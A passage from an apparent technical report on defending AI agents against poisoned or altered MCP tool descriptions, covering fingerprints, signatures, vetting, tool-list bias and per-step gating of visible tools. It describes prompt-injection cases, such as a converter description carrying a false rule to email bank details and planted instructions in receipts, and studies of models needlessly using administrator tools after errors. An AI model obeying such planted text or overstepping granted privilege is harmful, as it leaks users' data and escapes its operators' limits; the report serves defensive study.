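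Their program, SCAN-MCP, searched the code of 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers for flaws like this. It produced 27,123 reports, and 8,422 of them (31%) involved a chain of tools. Most of the reports are unconfirmed, so the 31% does not show how common such flaws are. In a sample of 100 servers, the researchers reproduced 124 of 150 reports by hand, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. When they ran only the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains, the harmful effect never occurred.

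This is good evidence for testing combinations, but manipulated descriptions are a different problem. The study looked for coding mistakes in servers it assumed were honest. It also searched only for chains within a single server, while the office assistant mixes tools from five providers.

A set of $n$ tools has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs in which one tool could pass its output to another. The office assistant's eight tools make 56 pairs, which a person can review in an afternoon, and a ninth tool would add 16. A host with 800 tools has 639,200 pairs, so a reviewer needs a way to choose which ones to check.

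A sensible place to start is with pairs of tools where one reads private data and the other can send data out, such as `read_file` and `send_email`. According to the MCP maintainers' March post, several open proposals would add metadata about such capabilities, so that a client could detect when a session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If servers fill in that metadata themselves, clients will need to distrust it as much as today's annotations.

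### Fingerprints and signatures

Once the reviewer approves a tool, the host should record exactly what the reviewer saw. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short fixed-length value, which serves as its fingerprint:

$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{name, title, description, schemas, annotations})$$

Changing a single character of a tool's definition gives a completely different hash $h$, and there is no practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. The host recomputes $h$ whenever it fetches the definition and compares the result with the stored value. It must first put the fields in a fixed order, or a harmless reordering will look like an edit.

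In tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, edits that changed about three tokens on average led models to select the malicious tool in 19% of trials. A person comparing two versions could easily overlook such a small edit. A fingerprint shows that the text changed but not how, so the host should also keep the full approved text.

A digital signature adds information about who approved a tool's description. The publisher signs the description with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true, that the code matches it, or that the publisher still controls the key.

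The two checks catch different events:

| Event | Fingerprint check | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key edits the approved text | Fails | Fails |
| The publisher signs a new, misleading description | Fails | Passes |
| The description misled the reviewer from the start | Passes | Passes |
| The server's code changes but the text doesn't | Passes | Passes |
| An impostor signs a lookalike tool with the impostor's own key | Has nothing to compare | Passes, unless the host expects the real publisher's key |

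The third and fourth rows matter most for the converter. If its developer wrote the false rule about bank details into the first version and the reviewer missed it, the malicious description would keep passing the fingerprint check. And since the converter runs on the developer's server, the developer can start storing every amount it receives without changing the description.

### Changes after approval

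In a rug pull, a provider offers a harmless tool description, waits for approval and then replaces it with a malicious one. An intruder who takes over the provider's server can make the same replacement. MCP allows tools to change, so the change alone doesn't violate the protocol.

Under the July 2026 revision, a client now receives notices of changed tool lists only if it opens a subscription and asks for them, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Servers must also state how long a client may treat a tool list as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The Model Context Protocol announcement presents the time limit as a way to avoid fetching lists unnecessarily.

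The revision also forbids servers to vary their tool lists between connections. This helps a reviewer, who should now get the same list as the agent if both use the same credentials at the same time. But a malicious server can ignore the rule. It can also change a description without sending a notice, and even a notice wouldn't contain the new text.

The developers of MCP's software kit rejected a report about rug pulls from Shaikh and Montaruli, replying that the right protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about the notification, but a host that reviews only the calls has already let the new description into the model's input. A fingerprint check can stop the text earlier. The specification's page on tools requires neither this check nor fresh approval after a change.

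The host should make the comparison every time it fetches a list, before the new text reaches the model. In the twelve frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, this happens at most once per session. A host that refreshes its list every five minutes has to check every five minutes. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. That seems a fair reading of how it handles descriptions, although the protocol did little there before.

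When a fingerprint doesn't match, the host should withdraw the tool and show a reviewer the old and new versions side by side. Keeping the old description is risky because the function behind it may have changed too. A new tool on an already approved server has no stored fingerprint, so it should also wait for approval.

This can cause delays. If the payment firm corrects a spelling mistake on a Friday evening, the assistant can't pay invoices until someone looks at the change. If a company can't tolerate such delays, naming a second person who can approve changes is a better solution than approving them automatically, which would make the rug pull possible again.

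### How much signing and vetting help

Several researchers have proposed building signatures or similar guarantees into tool definitions. One proposal that Shaikh and Montaruli cite is ETDI (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025). It aims to prevent tool squatting and rug pulls by tying tool definitions to OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, and adding access policies.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested a layered defence on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 in a simulated company with six tools. The defence combines signed descriptions, a second language model that vets each tool before use, and a simple rule-based filter.

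| Protection | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP safeguards | 41.2% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Signed descriptions | 47.0% | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| Rule-based filter | 51.5% | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| Vetting by a second model | 63.6% | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| All three | 72.2% | 78.4% | 21.6% |

All three layers together still let through more than a quarter of the attacks, and the agent failed at more than a fifth of its tasks. Vetting accounts for much of both effects. It may interfere with legitimate use more than the table shows, because another table in the same paper lists its false positives at 28.2%. The last two columns add up to 100% in every row, so they are evidently one measurement shown two ways.

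The 5.8-point gain from signing is a poor measure of its value, because the attacks in this comparison used descriptions that were misleading from the start. The researchers note that signing doesn't prevent those. Signing is better judged on descriptions that change after approval. In a separate test of such changes, all the layers together blocked 74%. A host that strictly refused altered text would have blocked all of them, so the 74% probably reflects the researchers' decision to relax validation for this attack more than any limit of signing.

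The researchers wrote the malicious descriptions themselves, tested a single choice of tool each time, and left trials in real deployments to future work. For the office assistant, the most useful result is the burden of vetting during use. A company can instead have a second model vet each description once, at admission. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time and doesn't interrupt an employee's task. Vetting at admission can't take the employee's request into account, though, and the second model may be misled by the same wording as the first.

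### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The attack works on products that people use. Shaikh and Montaruli report that researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025 that hidden instructions in tool descriptions could make Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor leak data. Jamshidi and colleagues also refer to reports of poisoned and altered descriptions in MCP deployments, but their own experiments used invented examples.

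The surveys document many careless descriptions and many flaws in code. Some of the flaws are serious enough to fix. Zha and colleagues reported one in a widely used browser-automation server, and it was patched after first being ruled out of scope. But neither survey estimates how many descriptions were written to manipulate agents. The figure of 5 hostile tools per 1,005 in the scanner example is therefore an assumption, and the true share could be far lower or higher.

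None of these studies identifies a company that lost money or data because of a manipulated description. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since such an attack can leave logs that look normal. If registries archived every version of every description, they could see how often approved text changes and whether instructions about other tools are added and later removed.

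## Presenting tools so that the choice rests on what they can do

Among tools that pass an admission review, wording and place in the list can still affect which one the model chooses. The host builds the model's input, so it can move facts into fields, drop sales text, shuffle the list and add information that no provider supplied.

Suppose the office assistant has two payment tools, and one provider describes its tool as "The payment tool finance teams love. Pays supplier invoices up to €10,000." The host could show the model this instead:

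| | `fast_pay` | `pay_invoice` |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Pays a supplier's invoice | Pays a supplier's invoice |
| Maximum payment | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Failed calls in the last hour | 0 of 12 | 1 of 15 |

If the invoice is for €12,000, the row that decides the matter is now easy to find.

### Limits in fields

Wang tested a simpler version of this in the format study of *Advertising to Agents*. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini again chose between two tools for the four tasks with numeric limits, and the praised tool's limit was always too small for the task. The table shows how often each model picked the tool that could do the job.

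| What the model saw | nano | mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with praise on the weaker tool | 49% | 89% |
| Fields, with the praise in a field of its own | 75% | 87% |
| Fields without the praise | 88% | 100% |

The rise from 49% to 88% overstates the effect of fields alone, because nano already picked the right tool 84% of the time in prose without praise. Fields mainly made praise less harmful. Praise lowered nano's accuracy by 35 points in prose and by 12.5 points beside fields. On mini, the layout made no clear difference, and the whole gain came from removing the praise. Wang made these comparisons after seeing the data, but they suggest that a host should remove sales text first and treat fields as a useful addition.

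With fields, the model still has to compare a tool's limits with the request. In the file task, which compares megabytes with gigabytes, nano chose wrongly 30% of the time with fields and no praise. Stating limits in the units that requests use would remove the need to convert. For limits on region or language, both models chose correctly every time in every format.

A host without reliable fields can have a model rewrite each description in neutral language. Sneh and colleagues told the rewriting model to remove opinions and attempts at manipulation. This worked far better against fixed praise than against tuned text. A rewrite also keeps any false statement that sounds factual. Deleting sales language has the same weakness, since Dai and colleagues designed their hostile descriptions to read like those of legitimate tools.

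Fields can keep out hostile instructions as well as praise if the host restricts what may go in them. For example, a maximum payment field that accepts only a number and a currency can't hold a false rule about emailing bank details. A free-text "Provider description" field could hold that rule, and so could argument descriptions copied unchanged from the provider's schema. Wang's listings contained no hostile instructions, so the format study doesn't measure this benefit.

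### Order, labels and warnings

Shuffling the list of tools for each request is fairer to providers but doesn't improve the individual choices. When Wang's tool descriptions were written as prose with praise, nano picked the capable tool about 85% of the time when it was listed second and 14% when it was listed first, so a random order would still give the user the wrong tool about half the time. When the descriptions used fields and no praise, the gap shrank from 71 percentage points to 20.

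Shuffling the list of tools cannot cancel the effect of wording. In every trial of an exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the tool with sales language, wherever it was in the list. The host also loses some of the savings from cached lists when it changes the order.

Another approach is to leave the sales text in and tell the model about it. Wang tried a "Sponsored" label, a three-star "commercial partner" rating, and a warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners. The second column shows how often the models picked the sales-heavy tool without disclosure, where 50% would mean no preference. The other columns show how much disclosure changed that rate, in percentage points.

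| Model | No disclosure | Sponsored label | Star rating | System-prompt warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −3 | −13 | +1 |
| o4-mini | 99% | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | −29 | −15 | −12 |

The label barely affected DeepSeek. It helped on the three OpenAI models, but they still selected the sales-heavy tool more often. It went too far on Claude, where the tool's share fell to 34%, which would be unfair to a sponsored tool that was just as good. The warning affected only Claude.

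These figures cover only three task areas. After allowing for variation between task areas, several of the label effects, including Claude's, are indistinguishable from zero. Labeling also requires knowing which provider paid for promotion, so it would miss an attacker who publishes a tool without paying anyone.

Providers are unlikely to solve the problem by toning down their own descriptions. Wang explains why with a small game. Suppose two equally good tools share all the traffic, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of a pick by $\kappa$. If both providers use praise, each gets half the traffic. A provider that stops gets only $1/(\kappa+1)$. As a fraction of its fair half share, the loss is

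$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{\kappa+1}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}$$

With all four kinds of praise, $\kappa$ was about 23 on nano and 10 on mini, so the loss would be 92% of the fair share on nano and 82% on mini. Each provider would pay almost that much for praise, although neither gains any traffic when both use it. If the host or registry removes the praise and shuffles the list, $\kappa$ becomes 1 and the incentive disappears. Wang recommends that registries make both changes and add fields for limits, but has not tested the three changes together.

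### Filtering first, then choosing at random

The remedy in *BiasBusters* takes the final choice of tool away from the agent's model. Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, read the request and return only the tools that could handle it. A program then picked one of these at random, and the agent's model saw only that one.

They tested the filter on 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools that the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable. It kept 88.6% of all the suitable ones. On the bias measure described earlier, where 0 means an even split, GPT-4.1 mini improved a great deal:

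| | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses | 0.338 | 0.422 | 0.380 |
| Filter, then random choice | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.094 |

The remaining bias can come from the filter. It returned exactly the right set of tools for 69% of requests, and when only two tools were suitable, it missed 23% of the suitable tools. A tool that the filter regularly misses is rarely picked, even if all the tools in the filtered set have an equal chance. In the weather group, one tool stayed underused even with the remedy, perhaps because the model had trouble calling it correctly.

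An even draw also ignores differences that matter to the user. If five tools can translate a letter but one costs ten times as much, it still gets a fifth of the requests. The method suits a marketplace meant to treat similar providers alike, provided the host first removes unsuitable tools.

### One hostile tool in a fair draw

Suppose five payment tools pass the filter and one of them is hostile. It can pay invoices, so the filter correctly classifies it as relevant. A uniform random choice among the five then selects it 20% of the time. This is much better than the 90% rate at which a model might choose it because of a well-tuned description, but still far from safe.

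The risk also adds up over repeated draws. If the host draws again for each of ten payments, the chance that the hostile tool handles at least one is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

A biased model that always preferred the same honest tool would never have used the hostile one. Picking a tool at random once and using it for every payment leaves a 20% chance that all payments go through the hostile tool.

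The attacker can also publish copies. With $m$ hostile tools and four honest ones, the hostile share is $m/(m+4)$:

| Hostile copies | Share of picks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 80% |
| 36 | 90% |

The host could give each provider one chance in the draw, however many tools it lists, but it would have to know which tools belong to the same provider. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that names, descriptions and schemas cannot establish this, because another server can copy all three. When they gave the attacker several tools, models either picked an attacker's tool more often or asked the user for clarification more often. Asking is safer than guessing, but the user may be no better than the model at telling the providers apart.

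Even verified accounts may not be enough protection in an open registry. According to *ToolFlood*, publishing in one takes only a free GitHub account or a cheap domain, usually with no identity check or limit on the number of tools. In its tests, hostile entries making up about 1% of a large catalogue filled the whole shortlist for up to 95% of requests. When that happens, a random choice from the shortlist always picks one of the attacker's tools. For payments, the company should therefore choose the provider itself rather than let the agent pick one at random.

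### Showing which tools are working

The host also has information that no provider's description contains, such as which calls have just failed. *Agent Harness Awareness* (Agrawal and Nagpal, 2026) tested whether models choose better when they see this information. In its ToolRoute test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had to either fetch a customer record through one of two equivalent tools or wait. The host measured each tool's recent successes, speed and errors.

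The models made 72 decisions in each of three conditions. The neutral condition used the same fields as the real health data but gave both tools equal values, to test whether the extra text alone affects the decisions.

| Health data shown | Record retrieved | Average avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 4,826 ms |
| Neutral values | 69.4% | 4,252 ms |
| Measured values | 95.8% | 131 ms |

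The cost column isn't a measured delay. For a tool with average response time $\ell$ and recent failure rate $p_f$, Agrawal and Nagpal set the cost at

$$c = \ell + 10{,}000\,p_f + 10{,}000\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{marked as down}]$$

in milliseconds, and counted how far the chosen tool's cost exceeded that of the best option. A tool that takes 200 ms and fails three times in ten therefore costs 3,200 ms. The researchers chose the penalties, so the completion rate is easier to interpret than the 97% fall in cost.

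With measured values, the models chose the better tool all 69 times they chose one. In the other three decisions, one for each model, both tools were in poor condition and the model waited. The test counted waiting as a failure because the record never arrived, but for a payment it might well be the right decision.

A smaller test used real network requests on a local machine, with deliberate faults. The models succeeded in 9 of 9 cases with measured health data, 5 of 9 with neutral values and 6 of 9 with none. Without measured data, they chose `tool_alpha` in 17 of 18 decisions, even though `tool_beta` often came first in the list of options. Measured data overcame this preference, which may have arisen because the task text always mentioned `tool_alpha` first.

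Agrawal and Nagpal didn't test outdated measurements, retries after a failure, or tools that differ in price and quality. They would leave routine switching between identical tools to ordinary software. Health data has a more basic limit for security, because a hostile tool can also be fast and reliable.

### Showing how much authority a tool has

Over-privileged selection means choosing a tool with more authority than the task needs when a weaker one would do. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether labels showing each tool's privilege make this less common. It used ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of them can complete the task. For example, to change an employee's manager,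 the agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database.

The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool would succeed. The agent had five turns. The researchers compared five conditions:

- no extra information
- a label on every tool, such as "[Privilege: write, cost 3/10]", with a sentence explaining it
- an instruction to use the least authority necessary and to retry at the same level after an error
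- both the labels and the instruction
- a control that gave each tool's typical response time in the same format as the labels

Each cell below gives the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones, followed by the share it completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | No information | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% / 6% | 41% / 5% | 30% / 11% | 16% / 13% |
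| Qwen3-30B | 63% / 12% | 48% / 14% | 21% / 24% | 7% / 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% / 69% | 4% / 41% | 8% / 63% | 2% / 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% / 4% | 6% / 6% | 5% / 19% | 1% / 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% / 6% | 6% / 14% | 4% / 20% | 2% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% / 19% | 19% / 22% | 10% / 40% | 3% / 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% / 51% | 2% / 52% | 2% / 69% | 0% / 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 12% | 1% / 15% | 1% / 30% | 1% / 20% |

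On Qwen3.5-397B, labels halved the early use of powerful tools, but the share of safely completed tasks rose by less than 3 points. The model often tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then turned to a powerful one, so the labels mostly delayed its use of powerful tools. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, and its overall use of powerful tools rose from 63% to 71%. Kimi was the main exception, as labels alone clearly increased its safe completions.

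Adding the instruction worked better on most models. But in this benchmark a retry at the same level always succeeds, so advice to retry helps more than it would during a long outage. On GPT-5.2 and Claude, safe completions were more common with the instruction alone than with the instruction and labels together.

A lower completion rate isn't always a worse result. Claude often tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That counts as an unfinished task, but many companies would prefer it to a direct edit of the database. Llama, however, had a real problem, as its total completion rate fell from 82% to 45% with labels, partly because it called tools that didn't exist.

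The response-time control did not clearly reduce the early use of powerful tools on any model, and on DeepSeek it raised that use by 12 points, so the content of the labels matters. In a smaller test on the two small Qwen models, replacing 30% of the cost figures with random values left most of the benefit intact. A company can therefore use imperfect labels, but models that follow them may also follow false ones.

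### Adding warnings to honest tools

A legitimate tool can still have a flaw in its code that lets an attacker misuse it. For example, if a file tool doesn't check the paths it receives, a crafted request could make it read a password file. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpellSmith, which adds a warning to the descriptions of tools that might have such flaws. The warning lists the sensitive operation, the risky arguments, the likely type of flaw and the calls that the model should refuse.

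The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on 792 malicious prompts aimed at 130 tools with known flaws. They also tried adding a step in which the model reconsiders each tool call. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one attack attempt succeeded.

| Warning in the description | Without the extra step | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| General warning | 28.4% | 1.5% |
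| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Warning about the identified flaw | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The best result, 0.1%, is one prompt out of 792. A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as a warning about the right one, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model more cautious in general. The study reports no results on ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how often that caution would block legitimate work. The extra step had a larger effect than any warning.

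Shi and colleagues assume that the tool's provider is honest and that the attack comes through the user's input. If the provider is hostile, the host's warning would appear alongside the provider's own instructions, and these tests don't show which the model would follow. A warning also leaves the flaw in the code, but for the company's own file service it could reduce the risk while the IT staff fix the path check. In the researchers' survey of fixed MCP flaws, fixes took 37 days on average.

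### Who verifies the fields

Fields, health data and authority labels help only if they are right, and Wang did not test how a registry would verify them. If the host copies "Maximum payment: €1,000,000" from a provider's description, a false claim now looks like a fact that the host has checked. The company therefore needs a source other than the provider's text wherever one exists:

| Fact | How the company can check it | What can still go wrong |
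|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity | Match the server's address or key to the one confirmed at admission | An intruder takes over the real provider's server |
| Limits and coverage | Make test calls, including some just above and below the stated limit | The provider changes the service later |
| Speed and failures | Measure recent calls | The data goes out of date |
| Authority | List the permissions of the credentials that the host holds | Two tools can do more together than either alone |
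| What the provider does with data | Rely on a contract or an audit | The host cannot observe it |

Test calls aren't always possible. The company can check a currency converter against published rates in a few minutes, but it shouldn't send a real €50,000 payment to test a limit. A provider's test environment would help, though it may not behave exactly like the live service.

Existing tool metadata is sparse, so most companies will have to write the fields themselves. Of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues collected from 100 MCP servers, 18% had annotations and 13% had output schemas. About 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% included security guidance.

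One person can do this for the office assistant's eight tools. For 800 tools, a model could write the first draft. In the authority-label study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted labels for 3,264 tools from their names and descriptions. An independent rater agreed with the final class (read, write or administer) for 82% of a sample of 150 tools. In most disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where the label was "write". A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the "write" labels first.

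A draft based on descriptions also contains the provider's errors and omissions. Parkinson and colleagues say that labels must come from a source that the model's input cannot change, so the host should store the reviewed values separately from the provider's metadata. If the company can't verify something, such as whether a converter stores the amounts it receives, it should enter "unknown" in the field instead of the provider's assurance.

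## Limiting which tools are available at each step

Even with better labels, the model still chooses which tool to call, so a host can also make some tools unavailable. If the office assistant cannot call `pay_invoice` while it answers a question about the calendar, no description, email or mistake by the model can cause a payment during that task.

### Hiding a tool, refusing the call, withholding the key

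A host can restrict a tool by leaving its definition out of the model's input, refusing to run calls to it, or holding no credentials for it, but each method leaves a different gap.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the definition | The model reads the tool's text | The model writes a call anyway, and the host runs it |
| Refuse the call | The host runs the tool | The tool's description still affects how the agent uses other tools |
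| Withhold the credentials | The provider's service accepts the call | The tool needs no credentials, or another tool can do the same thing |

Hiding a tool's definition is weak protection on its own because the model can still output the tool's name. The name may appear earlier in the conversation, in another tool's description or in an attacker's email, and a name like `send_email` is easy to guess. If the host looks up the name among all its connected tools instead of only those it showed the model, the hidden tool runs.

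Refusing calls to a tool doesn't by itself stop cross-tool poisoning. If the host blocks calls to `convert_currency` but still shows the model its description, the false rule about bank details stays in the model's input. The host should therefore use the same list of allowed tools to build the model's input and to check calls.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of a healthcare agent, warns that a logged-in user can get around checks in the client by intercepting its traffic, so it recommends that MCP servers themselves limit each role to a subset of tools.

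Credentials still protect the company when the host has a bug. For a calendar question, the host could use a token that works only for the calendar. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, connect this to the confused deputy, an old security problem in which someone tricks a program, here the host, into misusing authority it legitimately holds. However, *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that someone has to manage narrow tokens and that they can complicate workflows.

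Such limits may not be common. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 8 of 35 developers described limiting which tools their agents could access or how the agents could use them, and 9 described access controls on data and tools. Other developers may have had limits they didn't mention.

### How often agents choose more authority than they need

Agents don't reliably limit themselves. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a benchmark they built and the authority-label study later used. Its scenarios cover eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario includes three weaker tools, and two language models and then two human reviewers checked that these were sufficient.

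In one scenario, a user asked to raise a service's request limit in a test environment from 100 to 500. Three ordinary tools could have made the change, but the small model Qwen3-4B immediately called `admin_api_config_override`, which skips the usual validation.

The table shows how often each model used a stronger tool while an ordinary one was still untried. The overall rate combines the study's five types of risk, and the other columns give the rates for three of them.

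| Model | All scenarios | Needless administrator rights | Skipped safety checks | Wider scope than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 83% | 87% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 73% | 74% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | 52% | 41% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | 50% | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 42% | 46% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32% | 37% | 29% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 27% | 19% | 18% |
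| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

These rates depend on the set-up. Parkinson and colleagues got similar rates for most of the models that both studies tested, but much lower rates for Llama and DeepSeek.

The temporary errors built into the benchmark make the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to one after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in another 35, it switched after two had failed. About nine in ten of its needless uses of stronger tools came after an error. A company that tests its agent only while every tool works would miss most of them.

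Yang and colleagues also told three small Qwen models to prefer tools with the least privilege and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced needless use of more privileged tools, but it helped less once ordinary tools had failed. Training the models for least privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%, with little effect on its general abilities.

After ordinary safety training to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 42% to 7%, but its needless use of stronger tools rose from 50% to 61%. This makes sense because the requests in the tool-choice benchmark aren't harmful. The user wants the change, and the only problem is that the agent makes it with a more powerful tool than it needs.

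Even a rate of 27% is too high for tools that move money. Removing the stronger tool brings the rate to zero, if the ordinary tools are enough.

### The tools for one expense report

Suppose the company adds three tools of its own to the office assistant. `draft_expense` fills in an expense report, `ask_approval` shows the draft to the employee and records the answer, and `submit_expense` sends the report to accounts for reimbursement. The assistant now has eleven tools. An employee asks it to file an expense report for a trip to Lisbon, using the receipts in the shared files.

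| Step | What the host has established | Visible tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee is logged in and wants a report | `search_files` |
| 2 | Where the receipts are | `read_file` |
| 3 | What the receipts contain | `draft_expense` |
| 4 | A draft exists | `ask_approval` |
| 5 | The employee has approved the draft | `submit_expense` |

A host that shows every tool would offer eleven at each step, and a fixed list for expense reports would offer these five throughout, while narrowing the list at every step leaves one. During this task the model never reads the converter's false rule, and if a receipt contains an instruction to email someone, the model can't call `send_email` because the host doesn't offer it.

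### Who decides what to show

Several designs can produce such a list. They differ in who makes the decision, and in whether hostile metadata can reach whoever makes it.

| Design | Who decides | From what information | Does the decider read providers' descriptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist | The host developer, in advance | The agent's purpose and the admission review | Only during the review |
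| Task filter | A retriever, a model or a set of rules, once per request | The request and usually the tools' descriptions | Usually |
| Per-step narrowing (AgenTRIM) | A filter, at every step | Tool interfaces verified before deployment, and the state of the task | Not if it relies on the verified record alone |
| Causal gating | A program, at every step | A record of what each tool needs, produces and risks | Not if the company writes the record itself |
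| Fixed plan | A planning model, before the agent reads outside content | The request and the tool definitions | Yes |

Text that arrives while the agent is running cannot change a fixed allowlist. But the list has to cover everything the agent does, so `pay_invoice` is available even when the agent is only summarising an email. The company can reduce this problem by running separate agents for payments, expenses and mail, each with its own short list.

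A task filter shortens the list of tools for each request, but if it compares the request with tool descriptions, a tuned description can get its tool onto the list. Even so, a filter sharply reduced attacks in the AgentDojo experiment. The host could avoid this weakness by identifying the type of request and using a list the company wrote for that type, though an unusual or mixed request might then get the wrong list.

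Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which verifies tools' interfaces offline, then adapts the set of available tools at every step and validates calls. A provider can't influence the filter by rewriting a description later if the filter works from the verified record, but a hostile description could influence it at any step if it rereads the provider's current text each time.

### The causal gating rule

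*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives an exact rule for narrowing the list of available tools. Each tool has a record of the facts it needs before it can run, the facts it produces, its cost and its risk. Searching and reading are low risk, reversible changes are medium risk, and sending, deleting, sharing outside the company and paying are high risk. A risky tool's record also lists authorisation facts, such as "the employee has approved the draft".

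At each step, a program looks for a route of tools from the facts established so far to the user's goal. It gives each route $r$ a score and takes the lowest:

$$\mathrm{score}(r)=\sum_{i\in r}c_i+\lambda\sum_{i\in r}\mathrm{risk}(\rho_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of tool $i$, which is 1 in the experiments, and $\rho_i$ is its risk level. The penalty is 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The company sets $\lambda$ according to how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid risk. The agent chooses a safe route that takes $d$ more steps than a route with one high-risk tool when $4\lambda>d$, so it takes a detour of three extra steps only if $\lambda$ is above 0.75.

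Let $F_t$ be the tools on the best route that could run next, $\alpha_i$ the authorisation facts that tool $i$ needs, and $s_t$ the facts established by step $t$. The host shows the model only

$$V_t=\{\,i\in F_t:\ \rho_i=\text{low}\ \text{ or }\ \alpha_i\subseteq s_t\,\}$$

After step 3 of the expense report, the next tool on the route is `submit_expense`. The gate removes it because it is high risk and the employee hasn't approved anything yet, so $V_4$ is empty. The program then offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that can supply the missing fact, which is `ask_approval`. If no tool could supply it, the program would offer no risky tool and ask for a person's help. `draft_expense` is medium risk and passes the same gate, but the employee's login can serve as its authorisation.

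The rule depends on what can establish that an action is authorised. Iyer and Babu allow only trusted steps to do this, such as a user's confirmation or a check by the system. A sentence in a receipt stating that the employee has already approved the report must not count as authorisation.

### What the gating experiment found

Iyer and Babu built 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation to use it. They planted instructions in emails and files, with three versions for each of these 80 tasks. They then tested a scripted agent that obeyed a planted instruction whenever the tool it named was visible. This agent is the worst case, so the test isolates the effect of limiting which tools are visible.

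| What the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Tools that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next tools on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, $\lambda=2$ | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

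The keyword shortlist removed about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still on the list.

The gate accounts for the 0%, since no planted instruction succeeded at any value of $\lambda$ tested. A low $\lambda$ made the agent fail at legitimate work. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the program kept choosing a risky shortcut that the gate blocked, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed.

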